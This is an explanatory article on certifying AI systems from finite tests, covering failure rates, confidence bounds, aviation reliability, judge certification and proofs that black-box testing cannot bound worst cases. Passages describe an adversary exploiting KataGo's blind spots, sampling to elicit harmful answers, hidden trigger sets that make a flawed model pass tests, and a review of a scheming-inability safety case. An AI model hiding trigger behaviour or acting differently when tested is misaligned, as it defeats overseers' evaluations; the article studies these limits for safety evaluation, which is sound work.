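# Certifying worst-case properties of learned AI systems from finitely many samples

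## Failure rates, rare failures and the worst case

A learned system, such as an image classifier, a game-playing program or a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Developers can't check what it will do by reading through rules, so they mostly test it by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. Certification is the attempt to derive a guarantee about untested inputs from those results.

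A developer can run thousands of tests, perhaps millions, but the possible inputs vastly outnumber them. The board game Go alone has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Developers also train models to do well on average, and Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model can do well on average while producing terrible outputs on very rare inputs.

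Suppose a developer builds an assistant on a large language model to answer the public's questions about medicines. The developer tests it on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and it handles all of them acceptably. The developer then releases it and expects 10 million questions. How badly it could behave after release depends on what "badly" means, and at least three meanings are in use.

### The property and the two distributions

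Testing requires a property, which is a yes-or-no condition that the system's behaviour has to meet. For the assistant, the property is that no answer recommends more than the maximum safe dose. A failure is any violation of the property.

A judge, human or automated, must decide which answers are violations. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, call this judge an oracle, which can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Under their definition, once an answer becomes harmful it stays harmful, whatever text follows. Results depend on the definition of a violation, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports them three ways: counting only harmful answers, then adding answers where the model should have refused and did not, then adding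 gibberish as well. Any statistical guarantee applies only to the judge's verdicts and doesn't account for harmful answers the judge misses.

The test distribution is the probability distribution from which the developer draws test inputs, and the deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The two may differ. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, and a buyer who lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

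Even with one distribution, accuracy on a fixed list of questions is a different quantity from accuracy on the questions the list stands for. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Executive Gov, a trade outlet, describes the second as an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The assistant's benchmark accuracy is 100 percent, which can be established without statistics, but the developer wants to know about the questions that were not on the list.

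### Three quantities

The failure probability is the chance that one input drawn from a stated distribution makes the system break the required property. It is an average over inputs and does not measure how bad each failure is.

An extreme quantile needs a score for severity. For the assistant a natural score is the recommended dose divided by the maximum safe dose, so that anything above 1 is a failure. The one-in-a-million quantile is the highest score that at least one typical question in a million reaches. Loosely, it is the worst of a million typical inputs. (Only loosely, because the worst of a million actual draws varies from one draw to the next. With a smoothly varying score it lands above the quantile about 63 percent of the time, which is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ for n equal to a million.)

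The worst case is the most severe behaviour over all permitted inputs, however improbable the input, and its definition does not involve a probability distribution.

Two hypothetical assistants show how much these can differ. In the upper rows, the last two columns give the recommended dose as a multiple of the safe maximum.

| | How often it comes up | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
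| Routine question | almost always | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Question that uses an obsolete unit | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Obsolete unit and a misspelt drug name | 1 in 10 billion | 1.5 | 40 |
| **Failure probability** | | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| **One-in-a-million quantile** | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Worst case** | | 1.5 | 40 |

A and B fail on exactly the same questions, so they have the same failure probability and counting failures cannot distinguish them. Each has about a 90 percent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure. Over 10 million questions, each would recommend roughly 100 mild overdoses. B's fortyfold overdose has only about one chance in a thousand of appearing in those 10 million questions, but someone who knows the wording that triggers it can produce it on the first attempt.

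Two systems can also have the same failure probability but different quantiles. If the doubly odd question came up once in 500,000 instead, the two assistants would still have equal failure probabilities, but B's one-in-a-million quantile would rise to 40 while A's stayed at 1.5.

Real systems show similar gaps. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that some language models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks had substantially different estimated failure rates. A small subset of inputs accounted for most of the failures. Benchmark accuracy and estimated failure rate both measure average performance, but benchmark accuracy measures it more coarsely.

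The gap between average and worst case is wider in Go. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions where KataGo blunders. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary with a different strategy beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games at a modest search setting.

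The 97 percent figure describes games that an opponent chose for their effect, so it is not KataGo's overall failure probability. KataGo hardly ever loses to ordinary opponents. The figure is also only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, because a search for failures can miss worse ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Finding a failure proves that one exists, but a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

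Some researchers deliberately aim for something between average and worst-case performance. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train image classifiers to withstand most small changes to a picture rather than all of them, because training against the worst change tends to lower ordinary accuracy. Extreme quantiles are also a middle ground, since they are much more demanding than an average but still leave out sufficiently rare events.

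### Independence, exchangeability and confidence

To conclude anything about untried questions, the developer needs an assumption connecting them to the tried ones. The usual assumption is independent sampling, which means that every question comes from the same distribution and that knowing some of the draws does not help predict the others. It is easy to violate by accident. If the developer writes 100 questions and has a program produce 100 paraphrases of each, the resulting 10,000 tests cover only 100 topics. The developer also has to finish the assistant before drawing the questions. A developer who has spent a month repairing the assistant on the same questions learns little about untried ones when it passes them all.

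A weaker assumption, exchangeability, often suffices. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that "is equally likely to appear in any order". For the assistant, this means that every ordering of the test and deployment questions is equally probable. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) illustrates the idea with a bag of shuffled tiles, each with one observation written on it. If the observations are exchangeable, someone who sees only the contents of the bag can guess the original order no better than by drawing the tiles out at random.

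Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose one coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, another lands tails 90 percent of the time, and you pick one at random and toss it twice. The probability is 0.41 each for two heads and two tails, and 0.09 each for heads then tails and tails then heads. The tosses are exchangeable because swapping their order leaves these probabilities unchanged. They are not independent, because a first head makes a second head more likely. Random draws without replacement from a finite pile, such as last year's log of customer questions, are also exchangeable but not independent.

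Exchangeability fails when later questions differ in kind from earlier ones, for example because a new drug has come on the market or because users have learned that a certain phrasing produces odd answers. The order of the questions then carries information, so a shuffled sequence would no longer look like the real one.

Even with perfect sampling, a random draw of 10,000 questions might by chance miss a fairly common kind of failure. Statisticians deal with this by attaching a confidence level to a bound, which is the probability, over the random draw of the tests, that the bound is correct. A typical result reads "with 95 percent confidence, the failure probability is at most p". The failure probability is the chance that the assistant fails on the next question a user asks. The 95 percent means that if a thousand developers each tested the same assistant on their own fresh sample and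 computed a bound in the same way, about 950 or more of their bounds would be correct.

The 95 percent confidence level belongs to the procedure that produces the bound. It is not the chance that this particular assistant meets the bound, although people often read it that way. The tutorial follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman, for whom a confidence level is a full probability only before the data arrive, and illustrates the point with a bet. Before the draw, odds of 19 to 1 on a 95 percent procedure are fair. Afterwards, one may want to withdraw the offer, because the data can show that this was one of the unlucky occasions. To speak of a 95 percent chance for this assistant, the developer would need a prior view of how common bad assistants are, which random tests alone do not supply.

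### Random questions and random answers

Language models add a second source of chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer the next. The software can instead pick the most probable fragment every time, which is called greedy sampling and makes the output repeatable.

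In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. The models are small, and an automatic judge scored the answers, so a few of the rare "harmful" answers may be the judge's mistakes. Increases this large are still hard to explain by those mistakes alone.

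In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. When each query gets a single sampled answer, the failure probability is the average elicitation probability over the distribution of queries, and very different systems can have the same average. For example, one assistant might fail every time on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest, while another might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any query. Asking 10,000 different queries once each cannot distinguish the two assistants, but asking each of them twenty times a query that the first always fails would.

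Researchers therefore have to say which source of randomness they mean. Wu and Hilton use greedy sampling, so all the randomness comes from the input. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and bound the probability of a harmful answer. The developer of the medicines assistant draws a question and samples one answer to it, and so averages over both questions and answers.

It is more useful to define the worst case as the highest elicitation probability over all permitted queries than as the most harmful text the model could conceivably produce. Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero, so the second definition would give nearly every model the same very bad verdict.

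### Ten thousand tests, ten million questions

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, assuming that the queries are independent and conditions stay fixed. If the assistant's failure probability is one in a million, it has a 99 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. In deployment it should fail about ten times, and the chance of at least one failure is above 99.99 percent. This is the arithmetic behind the remark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". It applies even if deployment differs from testing only in the number of questions.

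Failures this rare do occur in trained systems. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in 110,000 attempts from random starting poses. A run of 10,000 random tests would have produced no falls about nine times in ten.

If the sampling was sound, the developer's 10,000 failure-free tests put an upper bound of roughly 3 in 10,000 on the failure probability, with 95 percent confidence. The quantile relevant to this deployment, one in ten million, lies a thousand times further into the tail than the sample is likely to reach. The worst case may occur on a question that random sampling would never produce in the product's lifetime. To bound either of these, the developer would have to make assumptions about the questions or about the assistant itself.

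## Counting failures in random tests

The simplest certificate uses only the number of tests and the number of failures, so it applies to any system, provided that the tests are independent draws from the test distribution and the system doesn't change during testing.

### The zero-failure bound

If the assistant fails each test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the assistant would have about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 tests, so the developer can reasonably dismiss that value. If p were 1 in 100,000, the assistant would probably pass them all, so a clean run is hardly evidence against that value.

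The developer has to draw a line somewhere between these values. The convention is to pick a small probability β, usually 5 percent, and dismiss every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ β. Solving for p gives the limit

p ≤ 1 − β^(1/n)

with a confidence level of 1 − β. If the true failure probability is above the limit, a clean run happens at most 5 percent of the time, and the developer announces the limit only after a clean run.

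When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the 95 percent limit is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

For the assistant, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, which corresponds to 3,000 expected failures in 10 million queries. The assistant may never fail, but one with a failure rate of 0.03 percent would still have had about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. To lower the bound to one expected failure, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of queries in the deployment. Showing with the same confidence that the deployment has a 95 percent chance of no failures would take about 580 million.

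Developers still use the bound in this plain form. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to a detector of AI-written text, where a failure means flagging human writing as AI-written. To claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, a developer must test 2,995 human-written documents and get no false alarms. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a program that turns plain-English descriptions into a modelling language for engineers. The program reached an error-free result in all 604 cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5 percent for the mixture of prompts and language models tested. The paper does not extend this figure to arbitrary requests.

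### When some tests fail

The same reasoning works when the count is not zero. If k tests fail, the developer dismisses every p under which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of at most β. The upper limit is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β, summing from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0 only one term survives, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method. For the assistant it gives these 95 percent limits:

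| Failures in 10,000 tests | Upper limit on the failure probability | Failures this allows in 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.078% | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.170% | 17,000 |

A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit and splits the 5 percent chance of error between the two limits. Ten failures then give an interval from 0.048 to 0.184 percent. With no failures, the lower limit is always zero, so Nazeri and colleagues look for sound lower bounds on harm by other means.

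The method's true confidence is never below the stated level and is usually somewhat above it. The more familiar textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, works badly here because it has zero width after a run with no failures. Using it would mean certifying the assistant as perfect.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the limits of counting failures long before language models existed. The usual target for a civil airliner is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

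In the same year, Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to verify such a number by testing. Software does not wear out and its faults are present from the start, so the randomness comes from the inputs. Butler and Finelli give each input the same failure probability p and use 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average with one machine, and 114 years with 10,000 machines running in parallel.

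Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. An observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The system therefore has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. If we count queries instead of hours, the medicines assistant would have about one chance in a thousand of getting through 10 million queries without a failure. An observer can start with a more optimistic prior, but then most of the final confidence comes from that prior. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but will test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in that median before testing.

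Engineers had hoped to do better by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing reveals the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

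Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the target in about 16 months. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight controller is, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and 30 million test questions may be feasible. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is safe, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

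The best-known version of the argument, in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, concerns self-driving cars. The benchmark is the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

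Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported in September 2026 that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. That nearly matches RAND's mileage but does not by itself establish RAND's bound. Waymo's figures cover crashes with injuries, which the company puts at 82 percent below the human rate, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). A bound on deaths would need miles driven without a death, with the same software and the same kind of driving throughout. Strigini makes this point about keeping the software and driving the same in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and adds that RAND's conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

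More common failures are easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Fifty million miles were plenty for that comparison because they included dozens of crashes.

### Attempts that build on each other

All these calculations treat each input as a separate trial. But an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, may be able to build on its earlier steps, in which case the same test results can support very different conclusions.

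Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four milestones that an agent must pass in order. The evaluators start the agent ten times just before each milestone, and it fails all forty times. They want 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures are enough to establish this for a deployment of up to 169 attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they are enough for only 10 attempts.

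The gap arises because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need consecutive successes. Let p be the agent's chance of passing any one milestone and B the number of attempts. An agent that always starts over needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of roughly Bp⁴ when p is small. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among the B attempts, which has a probability of roughly (Bp)⁴/24 and grows far faster with B. Both results also assume that, whatever the agent did earlier, its chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than it was from the evaluators' prepared starting point. The forty tests do not check that assumption.

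### Repairing the assistant and testing it again

Suppose three of the 10,000 questions had produced overdoses. The developer repairs the assistant, reruns the same questions, sees no failures and announces a limit of 0.03 percent.

The derivation does not apply to this rerun, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of a clean run on questions drawn independently of the system under test, and the developer has adjusted the assistant to these questions. In the extreme case, the repair is a lookup table with three corrected answers. The assistant is then certain to pass the old tests whatever its failure probability, so the clean run gives no information about that probability. The lookup table hardly changes the failure probability, and the evidence still supports a limit of about 0.078 percent, the one for three failures.

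A broader repair might remove a whole family of failures or create a new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and they see no remedy except running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. For the assistant, that means testing it on 10,000 newly drawn questions. Re-running the old questions still shows whether the repair worked on the ones that prompted it.

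New questions do not completely solve the problem if the developer keeps trying. Suppose the developer tests five versions, each on 10,000 new questions, and releases the first that passes. If all five are slightly worse than the limit, each has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 23 percent. The developer can account for the five tries in advance by allowing each a 1 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent, which raises the limit from 3/n to 4.6/n.

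Even without changing the assistant, a developer can go wrong by restarting the count after every failure, because 10,000 passes in a row will eventually occur. With a failure probability of 0.03 percent, this takes about 63,000 tests on average. For this reason, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* requires the developer to fix both the system and the number of tests before looking at any outcome. A developer who wants to decide during testing when to stop needs a sequential method designed for that.

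### Judges that miss failures

The count includes only the failures that the judge notices. Suppose the judge misses 20 percent of overdoses and raises no false alarms. A random question then produces a recorded failure with probability 0.8p, and the clean run limits 0.8p to 0.03 percent. Dividing by 0.8 gives a limit of 0.0375 percent on p, or 3,750 failures in 10 million queries instead of 3,000.

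That calculation treats the 20 percent miss rate as known. In practice the developer would have to estimate it, for example by showing the judge 100 answers already known to be overdoses and finding that it misses 20. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is then 29 percent at 97.5 percent confidence. Allotting the remaining 2.5 percent error probability to the assistant's own tests raises their limit to 3.7/n. Combining the two limits bounds the failure rate at 0.052 percent with 95 percent confidence, which allows about 5,200 failures.

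A larger worry is that the judge's misses may cluster. If the judge cannot read an obsolete unit, it misses every overdose written in that unit, and testing it on a hundred known overdoses in milligrams will not reveal the problem. Dividing by 0.8 is valid only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* identifies a related problem in methods that rely on learned evaluators or inferred feedback. These methods can introduce dependencies into the data that break the certificate's assumptions, so a system can appear certified while violating its constraints.

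### Certifying a judge on its own training data

If judges matter this much, they are worth certifying too. The obvious method is to count a judge's errors on labelled examples held out from training, but labelled safety data are scarce and developers would rather train on all of them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives bounds that let developers use the same examples for both training and certification.

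A simplified version shows how this can be legitimate. Suppose b bits are enough to write down any judge that training could produce, so there are at most 2ᵇ candidates. A candidate with error probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of making no errors on n examples. The chance that at least one candidate with error probability p or higher makes no errors is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting that product equal to 5 percent gives a limit on p of about (0.69b + 3)/n, where the 0.69b term accounts for choosing the judge after seeing the data. The limit holds for every candidate at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. With 80 bits and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.58 percent, roughly twenty times the limit for a judge fixed in advance.

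A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound refines this by allowing some training errors and penalizing each candidate according to the length of its description. Lamb and colleagues leave an existing safety judge unchanged, train only a small add-on, and compress the add-on as far as they can. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, their most compact design reduced the add-on from 576 bits to 80.

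The experiments covered five judges on four benchmarks of 792 to 300,567 examples each, at 95 percent confidence. On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, the compact add-ons gave upper limits on the error rate of 16.9 to 22.6 percent. Standard add-ons, which took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, gave a limit of 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The compact add-ons' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the standard ones'.

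These are real guarantees for large models, and they require no held-out data. But they limit the judge's overall error, and the medicines developer needs a limit on its miss rate. If only one answer in 10,000 is an overdose, a judge that approves everything has an overall error of 0.01 percent and a miss rate of 100 percent. The guarantees also no longer hold if the developer changes the model that writes the answers, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or the mix of questions.

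### A certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing AI regulation on bounds on failure probability. They argue that the European Union's AI Act and NIST's risk framework both expect developers to show that a system's risk is acceptable, but that neither sets a numerical limit or provides a way to check whether a system meets one. Under their proposal, a regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer must then use two existing statistical tools to show that the system stays within the limit.

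The first tool, RoMA (Levy and Katz, 2021), takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many random variations of it. For each variation, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a score would cross the threshold for failure. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of one category and averages the results. It adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from the true mean.

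RoMA can therefore estimate a tiny failure probability without observing any failures, because it uses the bell curve to extrapolate beyond the range of the samples. The evidence for this extrapolation is encouraging but covers only moderate probabilities. On 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where exact calculation is possible, Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of the true value in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Random typing errors in text often violated the bell-curve assumption. The estimates were still close, at 94.44 percent against a true 94.61 in one case, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when the assumption fails.

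Their worked example, an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, is a proof of concept, and they have not tested a real system. Agreement to within 1 percent is no evidence of accuracy at one in a billion, where the answer depends entirely on the extreme end of the fitted curve. The averaging step also limits precision. *gRoMA* (2023) used one hundred images per category to score an image classifier, and found aeroplanes to be the most robust category. For scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin with a hundred images is about 12 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Shrinking it to 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. A failure rate per image also differs from a failure rate per hour. A camera system that processes ten images a second and fails on one in a billion fails about once in 28,000 hours, far more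 often than once in a billion hours.

### Failure probability as a legal standard

These problems concern one pair of tools, and the case for regulating by failure probability does not depend on those tools. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers set them for everything else in the same aircraft. Levy and Perl compare the target to a speed limit, which does not make every driver below it safe but sets how much risk society accepts so that people can get around. With a numerical target, the regulator has to choose that amount publicly. An outside laboratory can also show that a certificate was wrong by re-testing the system, without access to its weights, which is hard to do when the certificate rests on process documents.

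The objection is that a failure probability does not bound the worst case. The two hypothetical assistants in the previous section would receive identical certificates, although one can recommend forty times the safe dose. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic behaviour and so certify an unsafe system. They intend RoMA only for accidental failures, not deliberate attacks.

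Defenders can reply that hardly any useful technology has an acceptable worst case. Aircraft crash and medicines occasionally kill, and regulators respond by demanding lower probabilities for worse outcomes. The 10⁻⁹ limit in aviation applies only to catastrophic failures. A regulator of medical assistants could likewise allow a 0.03 percent chance of any overdose and a one in 10 million chance of a tenfold one. Levy and Perl's scheme already divides the total risk among separate failure modes, weighting each by how often the system encounters it.

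This is a good answer in principle, but stricter limits take more tests to check. A limit of one failure in 10 million takes 30 million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. The fortyfold overdose, which occurs on one question in 10 billion, would satisfy both limits anyway. Regulators might accept that risk as long as questions arrive by chance. But if somebody finds the wording and posts it online, the assistant's failure probability on the test distribution no longer applies to the questions it receives.

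## Proofs about what black-box testing cannot show

In black-box testing, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or internal activity. Ten thousand such tests without a failure were enough to bound the assistant's failure probability, but a short proof shows that no feasible number of them can bound its worst case.

### Two assistants with the same test results

Suppose we copied the assistant that passed all 10,000 questions and changed the copy to recommend forty times the safe dose in response to one particular question that was not on the list. The copy would give the same 10,000 answers. A certification procedure that uses only those answers must return the same result for both assistants, so if it certifies that the original never recommends an overdose, it also wrongly certifies the copy.

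Adding tests doesn't establish a worst-case bound until they cover every permitted question, whether or not the developer draws them at random. The developer can sometimes get a bound without testing the assistant. If a separate program blocks every answer that names a dose above the maximum, the developer can check that program instead of testing the assistant for overdoses.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a version of this for AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs on a computer. Their agent has a memory of k entries, each a whole number from 0 to B. The tester may present any memory contents and see what the agent does next. One safe agent steps through every possible memory state in turn. A tester who skips even one of those states cannot distinguish this agent from another that runs a dangerous program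 in that state and otherwise behaves identically. A tester who is never wrong therefore needs at least (B + 1)ᵏ + k − 1 queries, even if each query can depend on the earlier answers. For a memory of twenty decimal digits, that is about 10²⁰ queries, which would take about three million years at a million queries a second.

Software testing has the same limit. As *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, engineers who check a program against its specification by running it learn only about the paths the program took. Tests may also cover less than their number suggests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, and concludes that the argument's eleven tests of the model's situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones.

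### What random tests miss

The copy with one extra rule is an extreme case. We can see how much a realistic number of tests can miss by comparing two less contrived assistants. The sound one never recommends an overdose. The flawed one gives the same answers, except that it recommends an overdose whenever a question uses an obsolete unit. The questions they answer differently form the trigger set, and ε is the probability that a test question is in it.

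All m random tests miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If one question in 100,000 is an obsolete-unit question, the chance that 10,000 tests all miss is about 90 percent.

Srivastava uses this to bound how accurately anyone can estimate the harm in deployment. Each answer receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the developer wants to know the average loss over the deployment distribution. If an overdose counts as 1 and anything else as 0, that average is the probability of failure in deployment. Suppose a chain of clinics buys the assistant, and one in ten of its patients' questions uses the obsolete unit.

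| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| m | number of random tests | 10,000 |
| ε | probability that a test question is in the trigger set | 0.00001 |
| δ | probability that a deployment question is in the trigger set | 0.1 |
| L | the flawed assistant's average loss on trigger questions minus its average loss on other questions | 1 |

Whatever method the developer uses to turn the test results into an estimate, its expected error is at least

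(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for at least one of the two assistants. Here that comes to 0.023, or about 226,000 failures in 10 million queries.

When no test question falls in the trigger set, the developer has the same evidence whichever assistant is under test, and so must report the same estimate. The true failure probability is 0 for the sound assistant and 10 percent for the flawed one. An estimate of 0 is right for the first and 10 points too low for the second, while an estimate of 5 percent is off by 5 points for both. The two errors add up to at least δL, here 10 points, so the larger is at least δL/2, or 5 points. Multiplying this by the 90 percent chance of missing the trigger set gives 4.5 points, twice the bound in the theorem. Srivastava's proof gives the smaller figure because it counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values.

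This is consistent with the 0.03 percent limit that the developer obtained by counting failures. That limit applies to the test distribution, on which the flawed assistant fails only 0.001 percent of the time. The large error arises because the obsolete unit is 10,000 times as common at the clinics as in the tests. If deployment questions came from the test distribution, δ would equal ε, and the theorem's bound would be at most about 0.09/m, far below the 3/m that the developer already allows for.

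### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

Real testers don't have to draw questions at random. They can follow up on anything odd, as red teams (people who try to make a system misbehave) do. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who may ask anything and choose each question in the light of the earlier answers. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

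To defeat such a tester, the trigger set must have no pattern. Suppose every possible question has a random number between 0 and 1 attached to it, and the flawed assistant fails on exactly those questions whose number is below ε. The tester does not know the numbers and cannot learn anything about the next question's number from earlier answers. Each question, however the tester chooses it, therefore has probability ε of hitting the trigger set, and the chance that any of m questions hits it is at most mε. If none does, the flawed assistant has given the same answers as the sound one.

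With 10,000 questions and an ε of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.00000225, or about 22 failures in 10 million queries. For random tests, the bound was 226,000 failures in 10 million.

The bound is so much smaller because the random numbers have nothing to do with who will use the assistant. A deployment question falls in the trigger set with probability ε on average, just as a test question does, so the flawed assistant would cause only about 100 failures in 10 million queries. A developer who estimated zero could not be far out. (This assumes that deployment questions range over far more possibilities than the tester can try.)

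In the clinic example, the trigger set did have a pattern, which is why it could be rare in testing and common at the clinics. But the pattern also helps a tester who can ask any question, because someone who has heard about the clinics will try a question with the obsolete unit and find the flaw immediately. KataGo's blunders also had a pattern, which allowed the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained to find them.

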